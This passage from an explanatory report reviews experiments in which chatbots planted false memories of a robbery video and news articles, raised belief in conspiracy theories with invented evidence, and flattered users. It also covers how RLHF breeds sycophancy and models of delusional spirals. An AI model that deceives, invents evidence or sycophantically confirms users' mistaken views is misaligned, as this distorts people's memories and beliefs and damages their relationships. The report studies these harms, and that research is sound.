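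Researchers could safely study part of this by randomly assigning volunteers in a supervised session to a chatbot that asks neutral questions or one that agrees with everything. Both chatbots would discuss harmless claims with known answers. Testing the volunteers a month later would show whether any false beliefs had lasted.

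## Experiments in which chatbots created false memories and false beliefs

Researchers have tested whether chatbots can change what sober volunteers remember of a video or an article, or convince them of a conspiracy theory. The chatbots often succeeded within minutes, but in nearly every experiment the researchers had instructed them to mislead. The results are therefore better evidence that chatbots can mislead people than that they ordinarily do.

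### Questioning witnesses to a robbery

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) replaced the questioner in a misinformation experiment with a chatbot. Two hundred people watched a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security-camera video of an armed robbery at a store, without being able to pause it. They then played a short game of Pac-Man, after which the researchers randomly divided them into four groups of 50.

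One group answered no questions at this stage. The other three answered the same 25 yes-or-no questions about the robbery, five of which presupposed a false detail. One was about a security camera "in front of the store where the robbers dropped off the car", though the robbers had arrived on foot. Another was about a robber's tattoo, though none of them had one.

The groups differed only in how they were questioned. One group filled in an online survey. Another typed answers to an "AI police chatbot" that followed a fixed script regardless of what they wrote. The last group talked to a generative chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4, which commented on each answer. Its instructions were to describe an answer as consistent with the evidence if it was correct or accepted one of the five false details, and usually to elaborate. When one person agreed that there had been a camera where the robbers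 left the car, the chatbot called this correct, said the camera had probably filmed the vehicle, and praised the person's attention to detail.

Everyone then rated, on a seven-point scale, whether they had seen various details in the video, five of which were false. Any answer about a false detail on the "yes" side of the midpoint counted as a false memory. All but six people took the same test again a week later. The table gives the average share of the false details that each group accepted.

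| Group | Same day | One week later |
|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Generative chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% |

These percentages are shares of the details, not of users. Users of the generative chatbot accepted an average of 1.82 of the five details, or 36.4%, although Chan and colleagues sometimes write as if the chatbot had misled 36.4% of users. Given the average and spread of the scores, at least about two-thirds of users must have had one or more false memories.

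A week later, the group that answered no misleading questions accepted a fifth of the false details, twice as many as on the first day. They may have forgotten the video and guessed, or questions in the first memory test may have given them the idea of a car or a tattoo. The generative chatbot group still accepted more false details than this group, but the difference shrank from about 26 percentage points to 16. Its difference from the survey group was no longer statistically significant. Chan and colleagues suggest that false memories from chatbots may be more stable because their number stayed constant, but the other groups also partly caught up.

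The scripted chatbot did not do significantly better than the survey, so a chat window made little difference on its own. The generative chatbot's feedback probably mattered more. Chan and colleagues cite earlier research in which confirming feedback also increased witnesses' false memories. Their experiment had no human interviewer giving the same feedback, so it can't establish whether a chatbot is more dangerous than a person who asks leading questions. MIT Media Lab, where most of the team worked, nevertheless describes AI systems as having "an unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory".

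Chan and colleagues also link their result to sycophancy, which explains only part of what the chatbot did. One participant wrote that they weren't sure any robber had a tattoo. The chatbot replied that this did not match its records, but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported seeing one. A sycophantic chatbot would have accepted the doubt, but this one acted more like a police interviewer who has settled on a version of events and presses the witness to agree.

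Some participants may have answered "yes" without remembering a tattoo, because an apparent police system had just told them that the evidence included one. *The misinformation effect* (2026), which replicated a classic experiment without using AI, found that misleading information had a robust effect, but that part of it was explained by demand effects, in which participants give the answers they think the researchers want. Demand effects could also account for some of the generative chatbot's success, since it told people plainly which answers were right.

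The confidence ratings don't settle this, because they mix how sure people were with how many of them had a false memory at all. Confidence in false memories averaged 1.02 out of 3 with the generative chatbot and about half that in the group without questions. Any false memory scored at least 1, so an average below 1 must include people who had none. Confidence in accurate memories was similar in all four groups, at over 2 out of 3.

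### Talking over an article

*Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when someone reads an article and then discusses it with a chatbot. According to Hedrih (2026), in *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, 180 people each read an article about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the United Kingdom. The researchers then randomly assigned them to five groups of 36. One group did nothing further, two read a summary of the article by GPT-4o, and two discussed the article with GPT-4o. In each pair, one group received accurate information and the other received a mix of true and false points.

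Everyone then said whether each of 15 points had appeared in the original article. Ten had, and five were the misinformation. People who had talked to the misleading chatbot recalled more of the false points as being in the article, and recognised fewer of the true ones, than any other group. Another group had discussed the same articles with an honest chatbot, so the misinformation must have caused the errors, not the act of chatting.

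The evidence on summaries is less clear. According to the abstract by Pataranutaporn and colleagues, the misleading summary also increased false memories, but Hedrih reports that the increase was too small to rule out chance. With 36 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect. It also can't show why conversation had a stronger effect. Chatting may make people think about a false point and respond to it, or it may simply expose them to it for longer.

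People who had talked to the misleading chatbot were also the least confident in what they remembered, whereas in the robbery experiment confidence in accurate memories held steady. Some of those who talked to the misleading chatbot may have noticed that its version conflicted with the article and begun to doubt their own memory. This doubt could itself be harmful, because someone who distrusts their memory has more reason to rely on the chatbot's account.

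Later experiments did not repeat either study exactly, and several found that AI can distort memory without any conversation. Neuroscience News' *Flawed AI Summaries Distort Eyewitness Memory* (2026) reports research from Georgetown University and the University of Washington in which misleading AI summaries of a video reduced eyewitness accuracy from 84% to 45%. MIT Media Lab describes an experiment in which 200 people looked at images and later saw either the same images or altered versions. People who saw AI-generated videos based on AI-edited images had roughly twice as many false recollections as those who saw the unedited images.

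Spearing, Garreffa and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the impact of AI-generated misinformation on memory and perception*, also tested two safeguards. Their 432 participants read an accurate summary of a domestic-violence incident and, a day later, an AI-generated police report that was either accurate or contained errors. The errors impaired people's memory and changed how they saw the incident, especially if they identified strongly with the police. Checking the report for mistakes, or watching footage from an officer's body camera, largely reduced the harm. Footage can protect a witness because it provides an independent record, which Ruth doesn't have for her childhood summers.

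### Arguing for a conspiracy theory

Chatbots can also change what people believe about events they never witnessed. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 American adults. Each participant described a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. Only those who gave a rating between 25 and 75 went on to talk with a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue either for or against the theory. Participants then rated the theory again. Another AI system fact-checked the theories and classed 91% as false and 2% as true.

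The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with nearly all its safeguards removed. The researchers told it to make the strongest case it could and allowed it to invent evidence. From a starting average of about 55, belief rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference between the two effects was not statistically significant. However, large changes were more common towards disbelief, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points when the model argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

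People also rated the misleading chatbot as more collaborative than the other one, and its arguments as stronger and more informative. Their trust in AI rose after both kinds of conversation, but more after the misleading one. One reason may be that they had chosen theories they found partly credible, so the chatbot that promoted the theory supported their judgement, while the other challenged it.

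GPT-4o with its normal safeguards was almost as effective at promoting the theories. One participant began 49% confident that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour. After GPT-4o endorsed the idea and supplied false evidence, the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

*Deceptive explanations by large language models lead people to change their beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025), a preregistered experiment with 589 people, found deceptive AI explanations more persuasive than accurate and honest ones. Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage either way. They used conversations about theories that participants had picked themselves, which may explain the difference. Neither result suggests that people reliably notice when a chatbot is lying.

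### Truthfulness, refusal and correction

In their third experiment, Costello and colleagues told standard GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments instead of letting it invent evidence. The model then raised belief in the theories it promoted by an average of 4.6 points, less than before, but it remained about as good at arguing against theories, reducing belief by 11 points. The fourth experiment randomly assigned people to four newer models, which were again allowed to invent evidence. The table shows the results from all four experiments for models told to promote a theory.

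| Model | Conversations in which it tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 97% | 26.5% | +13.6 |
| GPT-4o, standard | 97% | 22.8% | +11.9 |
| GPT-4o, truth constraint | 85% | 5.9% | +4.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

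The truth constraint worked partly by making the model less likely to follow its instruction to argue for the theory. In about 15% of conversations it did not follow the instruction, and belief fell by 14.4 points. Often it started to lay out facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Even when it complied, it was only 64% as persuasive as without the constraint. Costello and colleagues attribute most of the constraint's effect to noncompliance, but a rough calculation from their figures suggests that less persuasive arguments mattered slightly more. If the constrained model had always complied, belief would have risen by seven or eight points. Less persuasive arguments would thus explain the drop in the increase from 11.9 points to seven or eight, and noncompliance the smaller drop to 4.6.

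A model can mislead people with accurate statements by picking suggestive ones and omitting context. In each of the three GPT-4o experiments, belief rose even in the quarter of conversations where the model's claims were most accurate. Among the newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief at least as much as Grok 4 and Gemini 3 Pro while making about half as many false claims. A safeguard that checks statements one at a time would miss this kind of persuasion.

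The comparison that shows the benefit of the truth constraint is also weaker than a randomised one, because Costello and colleagues recruited the third experiment's participants separately. These participants were about 11 years younger on average than those in the second experiment. The age difference probably matters little, since age did not predict how easily a chatbot could persuade someone.

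GPT-5.2 usually did not promote the theories. It argued against them in 62.5% of conversations, openly refused in another 15.6%, and complied in about a fifth. As a result, the people it was told to convince became less convinced. These figures may not hold for models released since, but GPT-5.2 shows that a capable, widely available model can resist an explicit instruction to mislead, which the other three mostly did not.

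The researchers also tested whether a correction could undo the harm. Everyone who had talked to a chatbot promoting a theory read a notice that the chatbot might have used false information. They then talked to a fresh copy of GPT-4o, which had the full transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, ending 5.8 points below its level before the first conversation. The participant who had become 99% sure of the theory about chemicals from aircraft finished at 10%.

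Conditions for this correction were unusually good. It came immediately, addressed the exact claims the person had just read, and included the researchers' admission that they had arranged the deception. A user who has spent weeks developing a theory with a chatbot would have none of these advantages. Participants gave their final rating straight after the correction, so the experiments also don't show whether its effect lasted.

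### Private belief and public posts

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to share it. When the models argued against the theories, the proportion of people willing to publish a post in favour fell by 24 percentage points. When the models argued in favour, it rose by at most about nine points, and none of the increases was statistically significant. Yet the two kinds of conversation had, on average, changed beliefs by similar amounts.

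Costello and colleagues suggest that people are more cautious about what they share publicly, perhaps because spreading falsehoods can damage their reputation. This caution helps public debate more than it helps the person who holds the belief. Ruth, for example, could stop speaking to her uncle without posting anything about him.

### Who changed most

Both research teams looked at which people were especially easy to influence. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs further in whichever direction the chatbot argued, while frequent AI users shifted theirs less. People with more education were slightly harder to persuade. Politics, religion and race made no clear difference.

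In the robbery experiment, people with more experience of chatbots formed fewer false memories, which fits the finding that frequent users were harder to persuade. But people with more general experience of AI formed more false memories. Chan and colleagues suggest that general familiarity with AI may not teach people that chatbots make errors. However, the two kinds of experience probably overlap, and including two overlapping measures in one statistical model can give their effects opposite signs for no meaningful reason. Age, gender, education and trust in the AI did not predict false memories.

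It is too early to conclude that using chatbots protects people, because researchers did not assign anyone to use them often, and sceptical people may use them differently. A person can also have plenty of experience writing emails with a chatbot but no practice judging what it tells them about their childhood.

### Chatbots without instructions to mislead

Companies don't normally tell their chatbots to insert false details into people's memories, but an ordinary chatbot could still lead users to confuse its suggestions with their own thoughts. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka, Goller and colleagues (2025) asked 184 people to think of solutions to problems such as plastic waste in the ocean and to write a sentence about each solution. They did each step either alone or with a chatbot. A week later, they tried to remember which ideas and sentences they had produced with the chatbot's help.

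Using the chatbot for only one step, either finding the idea or writing the sentence, caused the most confusion. When people had found the idea with the chatbot but written the sentence alone, their odds of correctly identifying the idea's source were 95% lower than when they had done both steps alone. For someone who would otherwise be right 90% of the time, this would mean being right about 31% of the time. People also overestimated how accurate they were.

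This confusion is a source-monitoring error, but Zindulka and colleagues tested whether people remembered who had come up with an idea, not whether an event had happened. A person can forget where a suggestion came from and still know that it was only a suggestion.

Chatbots can also help people remember. In *Collecting initial accounts using ChatCharlie chatbot improves eyewitness memory*, Dando and Adam (2025) had mock witnesses answer a chatbot's brief questions before a detailed interview with a human. This early account improved their recall in the interview, probably because recalling an event soon afterwards strengthens the memory. Together with the robbery experiment, this result suggests that the harm comes from what a chatbot asks and how it reacts to the answers, rather than from the use of a chatbot itself.

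### Childhood memories, vulnerable users and long contact

None of these experiments tried to make anyone remember an event from their own life. Accepting that a stranger had a tattoo requires only a small change to the memory of a video, and the person has little reason to care whether it is true. A childhood event that never happened would have to fit with what the person knows about their family. A chatbot also lacks the authority that a relative's account had in the mall studies. But it can use personal details the person has supplied and ask them to imagine a scene many times, both of which probably contribute to false memories.

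The volunteers also differed from the users who cause the most concern. They came from online research panels, and the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, which improves the data but may also remove people who are exhausted, confused or unwell. Costello and colleagues excluded anyone who already firmly believed their chosen theory, so their results apply to people who are undecided. Someone with a delusion might respond differently to a chatbot, whether it agrees or argues back.

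The conversations were also short. The robbery interviews took 10 to 20 minutes. In the conspiracy experiments, participants typically sent four or five messages, and the median conversation lasted between five and ten minutes. A rise of 13.6 points in five minutes could grow much larger if the person came back every night. It could also be most of what a chatbot can achieve, or fade by the following week.

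## How a chatbot's agreement can drive a user towards a false belief

In most of those experiments, the chatbot misled people because researchers had instructed it to. Ordinary training can produce sycophancy without any such instruction. A sycophantic chatbot endorses whatever the user seems to think, rather than promoting a particular falsehood. This may do little harm when the user is right, but it is risky when the user is mistaken or undecided.

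### Why training on approval produces agreement

During reinforcement learning, a second model, called a reward model, scores many of the chatbot's replies. To train the reward model, people compare two replies to the same message and pick the better one, and the model learns to predict their picks. If people tend to pick replies that agree with the user, the reward model gives those replies higher scores, and the chatbot learns to agree more often.

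In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used a dataset of human choices from Anthropic to estimate how well each of 23 features predicted which of two replies people chose. Agreement with the user's beliefs and biases was consistently among the best predictors. But reward training also favoured truthful replies, other things being equal, so the two preferences conflict mainly when the user is wrong.

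Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can magnify a small bias in the scores given to replies. In their idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each reply by e^(βr), where r is the reply's score, β is how hard the training pushes towards high scores, and e is about 2.72. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

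Suppose a model initially agrees with a user's mistake 20% of the time, or at odds of 1 to 4. If agreeing replies all score one point more than corrections and β is 1, the odds rise to 2.72 to 4, so the model agrees about 40% of the time. If β is 2, it agrees about 65% of the time. When corrections score higher, the same calculation gives a lower rate of agreement.

Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30–40% of the questions. Generating more replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the rest. Training on approval can therefore make a model more truthful on most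 questions while teaching it to repeat the user's mistake on a large minority.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta have since found that people's preference for agreement is weaker than this account might suggest. In *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they graded how agreeable the replies were in three datasets of people's choices between replies. In the Anthropic dataset, people preferred the more agreeable reply in 35.5% of comparisons and the less agreeable one in 24.9%, a gap of 10.6 percentage points. The gap was 8.6 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public compare models, and only 1.5 points in Community Alignment, which sampled people in five countries to study differences in values.

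The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, such as when the user had a fact right. But on false claims about morality and relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, while people in Community Alignment slightly preferred the less agreeable reply. People's preference for flattery, and so what models learn from it, therefore depends a lot on who rates the replies and what they think they are rating. A model could also learn a general habit of agreeing from data in which most of the agreement was deserved.

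AI raters may also contribute to the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model using scores from another AI system. When they emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness in that system's instructions, the trained model agreed inappropriately about three percentage points more often than when they played those values down. The effect was modest, even though the researchers had picked values that seemed likely to produce it.

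### How the GPT-4o update got through

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of training for approval going wrong in a released product. The update added a training signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from users, who were rating replies about their own ideas and feelings. Shapira and colleagues suspect that sycophancy is worse when the same person writes the message and rates the reply, because someone with a mistaken belief may prefer a reply that supports it.

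OpenAI blamed the clicks only in part. The update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, and each change had looked beneficial by itself. In the company's early assessment, the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The explanation is plausible and comes from the people with the best access to the evidence, but it doesn't establish how much each change contributed.

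OpenAI's checks before release did not catch the update's sycophancy. The automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy, as some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. No test specifically tracked sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good test and trial results and released the update, which it later called the wrong decision. The user trial was unlikely to catch the problem because it measured approval, which the model had become too good at winning.

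OpenAI said in its first statement on the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. OpenAI has since added sycophancy tests to its release process and said that problems with a model's personality can now block a launch.

### A rational user and an agreeable chatbot

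In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Kartik Chandra and colleagues built a mathematical model of how a chatbot's flattery could make someone certain of something false. They assumed the user reasons perfectly, so any false belief would have to come from the conversation and not from a lapse in logic.

In the simulation, the user is unsure about a question with two possible answers, such as whether vaccines are safe or dangerous. The true answer is that they are safe. Each round of conversation has four steps.

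1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her current beliefs. If she is 70% sure that vaccines are dangerous, she says so 70% of the time.
2. The chatbot draws some facts that bear on the question, like headlines from the day's news. One might be that a study found no link between vaccines and autism, another that a child had a severe allergic reaction.
3. The chatbot mentions one fact. An impartial chatbot picks at random and reports accurately. A sycophantic one picks whatever will most strengthen the opinion the user has just voiced, and may make it up.
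4. The user revises her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, and the next round begins.

The formula for the last step is:

pₜ₊₁(H) ∝ p′(ρ | D) × p(D | H) × pₜ(H)

H is one of the two answers, and pₜ(H) is the probability the user gives it in round t. D stands for the facts the chatbot drew, and p(D | H) is the probability of drawing them if H is true. ρ is the chatbot's reply, and p′(ρ | D) is the probability the user assigns to that reply if the chatbot drew those facts. The user sees only the reply, so she sums the right-hand side over every possible D. The symbol ∝ means that she then rescales her probabilities for the two answers so that they add up to 1.

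The formula is much simpler if the user doesn't know about sycophancy, because she then takes every reply for a randomly chosen, accurate fact. In the simulation, each fact has a 3/5 chance of favouring the true answer and a 2/5 chance of favouring the false one. A fact is therefore 1.5 times as likely under the answer it favours, so hearing it multiplies the user's odds on that answer by 1.5. If she starts at even odds and hears 12 more facts for the false answer than against it, her odds on it reach 1.5¹², or about 130 to 1. She is now more than 99% sure of something false. Chandra and colleagues call this a catastrophic delusional spiral because she might act on the belief, for example by cancelling a vaccination.

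A chatbot that can invent facts can confirm a user's false opinion every time she voices it. A truthful chatbot can only choose which of the facts it has drawn to present. If it draws two facts, and each has a 40% chance of favouring the false answer, it can confirm the false opinion 64% of the time (1 − (3/5)²), compared with 40% for an impartial chatbot.

The truthful sycophant can also confirm a correct opinion 84% of the time, so its influence depends on what the user tends to say. By these figures, it moves her towards the truth on average if she is less than about 71% sure of the false answer, and away from the truth if she is surer than that. Three more confirmations than contradictions are enough to raise her confidence in the false answer from 50% to 77%.

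### What the simulations found

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. When the chatbot was always sycophantic and could invent facts, half of the simulated users who were unaware of sycophancy became at least 99% sure of the false answer. The others became sure of the true one, because the chatbot amplified whichever opinion gained an early lead. The simulation's settings imply that less than 1% of users would become that sure of the false answer with an impartial chatbot. The rate was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when only a tenth of replies were sycophantic.

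The paper cites an estimate that leading models respond sycophantically 50–70% of the time. A rough calculation using the same simulation settings suggests that, at a rate of 60%, about one in three simulated users who are unaware of the sycophancy would reach 99% certainty in a false belief.

A chatbot that made up facts at random also caused spirals. It caused fewer than the sycophantic chatbot because its errors were unrelated to the user's opinion and so did not reinforce it.

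One of the two remedies the team then tried was restricting the chatbot to true facts. This lowered the rate, but the rate still rose with sycophancy and was significantly higher than with an impartial chatbot even when a tenth of replies were sycophantic. For a chatbot that always chooses the more pleasing of two true facts, the settings imply a rate of at most about 15%. In Costello and colleagues' experiments with people, GPT-4o also still increased belief in conspiracy theories somewhat when restricted to accurate claims.

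The other remedy was to tell the user that the chatbot might be sycophantic. A warned user works out from the replies both how sycophantic the chatbot is and which answer is true. Spirals became much rarer, but they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot when 10–50% of replies were sycophantic. Above that range, spirals became less common because constant agreement is easy to spot. The user then stops trusting the chatbot and stays unsure, so she avoids the false belief but learns little about the truth.

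Combining the remedies did not remove the risk either. For a user who knew about sycophancy, a sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts was more dangerous than one that invented them, probably because well-chosen facts are harder to recognise as flattery. Two real cases suggest that suspicion may not be enough to protect a user. Eugene Torres and Allan Brooks both came to suspect that their chatbots were flattering them, but both continued to spiral into false beliefs. Brooks believed he had made a fundamental mathematical discovery.

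### What the model leaves out

The simulated user reasons perfectly, but she is unusually exposed because she gets all her evidence from the chatbot. A single good outside source could undo much of its influence. Suppose that Ruth, the woman in the invented case, has reached odds of 130 to 1 that her uncle harmed her, and then finds records placing him abroad during those summers. If she considers the records 100 times likelier if he is innocent, her odds fall to 1.3 to 1, or about 57%. A real person might never look for such records, or might explain them away.

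The simulated user also has no friends to consult, as real users usually do. But heavy chatbot use might make real users less inclined to ask their friends. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, report that people's experience of human company changes in this way over time.

She also can't stop early, because every conversation lasts 100 rounds. The count includes anyone who passes 99% even once, even if she later changes her mind. Letting people leave early would lower the rate. But 100 rounds is short compared with some real cases. Mehta and colleagues studied 19 people who exchanged an average of more than 20,000 messages each with chatbots, and found in the logs that users and chatbots amplified each other's delusional statements.

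The model's assumption that a user chooses between two answers, starting at even odds, is harder to defend. Ruth could conclude that something else explains her unease, or that she will never know. People also rarely start out giving a far-fetched idea a 50% chance. A user who gives it a 1% chance would need 23 more confirmations than contradictions to become 99% sure of it. She would also voice the sensible opinion 99% of the time, and the sycophantic chatbot would agree with that. Chandra and colleagues acknowledge that a user who starts out closer to the truth is less likely to spiral. The model therefore explains how a user becomes convinced of one answer to an open question better than how she comes to take an outlandish idea seriously.

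People don't voice their opinions in proportion to how strongly they hold them. Someone who thinks it very unlikely that the neighbours are spying may still talk about nothing else because it frightens him. A chatbot that agrees with what he says would then be agreeing mostly with an idea he barely believes. A model that assumes people voice opinions in proportion to belief may therefore understate the danger.

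In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, the philosophers Nielsen and Osler (2026) object more broadly to treating delusion as a matter of confidence in a statement. They argue that psychosis changes a person's whole sense of what is real and shared with others, so describing a delusion as just a false belief is superficial. They propose that a chatbot can cause "existential drift", in which a person's world becomes more and more private but still feels like a common one because the chatbot seems to share it. Their argument is conceptual and they offer no data, but they describe a change that a single probability can't represent.

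The simulated rates also depend too heavily on the model's settings to be used to estimate how many people are at risk. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) gives a related account, in which a sycophantic chatbot's replies are a biased sample of the evidence. Batista and Griffiths also tested this account on people. Their results suggest that, in a classic reasoning task, using AI may worsen confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already thinks.

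### People who talked to agreeable chatbots

Experiments on people can show whether a chatbot's agreement changes what they think outside a simulation. The largest set of experiments on personal conflicts is in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026). The researchers first tested 11 models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every post, but the models endorsed the poster's behaviour in 51% of cases on average.

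In two experiments with 1,605 people, participants imagined themselves in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either affirmed or criticised their behaviour. In a third, 800 people described a real conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either sided with them or did not. Those whose chatbot sided with them felt more in the right, by about one point on a seven-point scale, and were about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. Both effects were larger in the imagined disputes. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received affirmation.

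People who received affirming replies also rated their trust in the chatbot 6–9% higher, and their willingness to return to it 13% higher, than people who received criticism. A warm or neutral tone made no difference to how much the replies changed people's judgement of the conflict. Telling people that a human had written the reply made no difference to their judgement either, although they trusted a supposed human more.

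Many participants described the affirming chatbot as objective or fair, perhaps because it rarely told them outright that they were right. Stanford University (2026) gives the example of someone who had deceived a girlfriend for two years by pretending to be unemployed. The model replied in measured language that this seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship. A user who mistakes such a reply for a neutral assessment has little reason to discount it.

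These experiments compared agreement with criticism and had no neutral condition because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as mild approval. Part of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves, and the experiments can't show how chatting with an agreeable model compares with not chatting. Also, believing you were right in a quarrel is a judgement, which is harder to call false than a claim about what happened.

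Shaoshuai Meng of Peking University wrote a letter to *Science* about the choice of Reddit users as the standard. In their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, Cheng and colleagues agreed that no single group of people is the perfect comparison. Close friends might side with the user more often than strangers do, or they might be franker because they have to live with the results. The team defended strangers as a reasonable standard because many users regard chatbots as neutral outsiders.

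*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes three experiments on political opinions, with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models. Short conversations with agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while chatbots that challenged them had the opposite effect. People preferred the agreeable chatbots and saw them as unbiased, but saw the challenging ones as highly biased. Agreeable chatbots also led people to rate themselves further above average on traits such as intelligence and empathy.

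The team also separated two parts of sycophancy. One-sided facts drove the changes in extremity and certainty, while validation drove people's enjoyment. This fits the model by Chandra and colleagues, in which the chatbot misleads by choosing which evidence to present. Removing compliments from a chatbot's replies could therefore leave most of the effect on certainty in place.

### Evidence that ordinary agreement may not polarise people

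The most serious challenge to these findings is *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, by the economists Conlon and Schwardmann (2026). They point out that Rathje and colleagues found an effect on political attitudes only when models were instructed to agree or disagree, and none from standard models. Their experiment also included a no-chat condition, which Cheng and colleagues lacked.

In one study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much to share with a stranger, or how to forecast the stock market. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then talked to an ordinary chatbot, talked to one instructed to be more sycophantic, or decided without a chat. The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, offering 63% more arguments for the person's leaning than against it. Yet it brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer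 together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with no chat. Of 249 researchers asked to predict the result, 82% had expected the ordinary chatbot to drive these people further apart.

Extra sycophancy weakened this effect but did not reverse it. People also found the more sycophantic chatbot less useful and less enjoyable. In the other experiments, people preferred agreement to criticism, but both findings may be true if users like some agreement and find more of it tiresome. If so, companies would have less reason to increase it than Cheng and colleagues fear.

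Conlon and Schwardmann think people's views converged because even slanted replies contained useful information. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot made people more accurate. Users who expect flattery can also allow for it, and the views of participants who used AI at least weekly converged more than those of other participants. This explanation is similar to the simulation of a user who knows about sycophancy, but Conlon and Schwardmann are more optimistic about how well people correct for it.

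The result is good evidence against the idea that any sycophantic chatbot pushes everyone to extremes. We can infer less from it about people in delusional spirals, because participants had only just met each problem, had little personal stake in it, and used the chatbot briefly. The chatbot also had relevant facts about investing or probability that they had overlooked. In a conversation about Ruth's childhood, it would have no such facts, and nearly all its information about her uncle would come from her.

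## Chatbots as therapists and companions compared with suggestive therapy

Therapists who searched for repressed memories knew little about a patient's childhood beyond what the patient told them, and a chatbot that talks to Ruth about her uncle is limited in the same way. A chatbot that copied their methods could mislead far more people than those therapists did.

### How many people confide in chatbots

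*Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026) reports that 65% of US adults in a May 2026 Elon University survey said they had used a language model in the past week, up from 52% in early 2025. Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on 'The Rise of AI Companions'* (2026) found that 27% of adult internet users have significant emotional or social interactions with AI. Kim (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아*, a Korean news article about the same research, reports that this share was similar across race, sex and education. Half of these users said chatbots made them feel better when they were stressed or upset.

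Craig (2026), in *Your Chatbot Is a Terrible Therapist*, gives a slightly higher estimate, with about a third of US adults and nearly 20% of adolescents seeking personal guidance from chatbots. These totals include both people who once asked how to placate a roommate and people who discuss their childhood every night, so they show that confiding in chatbots is common, but not how many people are in Ruth's position.

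### Six steps from therapy

The table rates the evidence that chatbots reproduce each step through which suggestive therapy led to false memories. "Shown" means there is direct evidence of chatbots doing this with real people. "Plausible" means the evidence comes from simulations, accusations or individual cases. "Untested" means nobody appears to have studied it.

| Step | Example from therapy | Do chatbots do it? |
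|---|---|---|
| Proposing a hidden cause | Holly Ramona's counsellor linked eating disorders to abuse | Plausible |
| Appearing authoritative | Patients trusted a professional to interpret their symptoms | Shown |
| Inviting imagination | Therapists used guided imagery and hypnotic regression | Untested |
| Repeating over many sessions | An Italian therapist questioned Sara in session after session | Shown |
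| Confirming what emerges | Holly's therapists assured her that she had not lied | Shown |
| Displacing relatives | Some patients cut off their families | Plausible |

These ratings describe chatbots' behavior, which is easier to establish than its effect on users. Confirmation is the only one of these behaviors for which an experiment has also measured false memories.

### Proposing a cause

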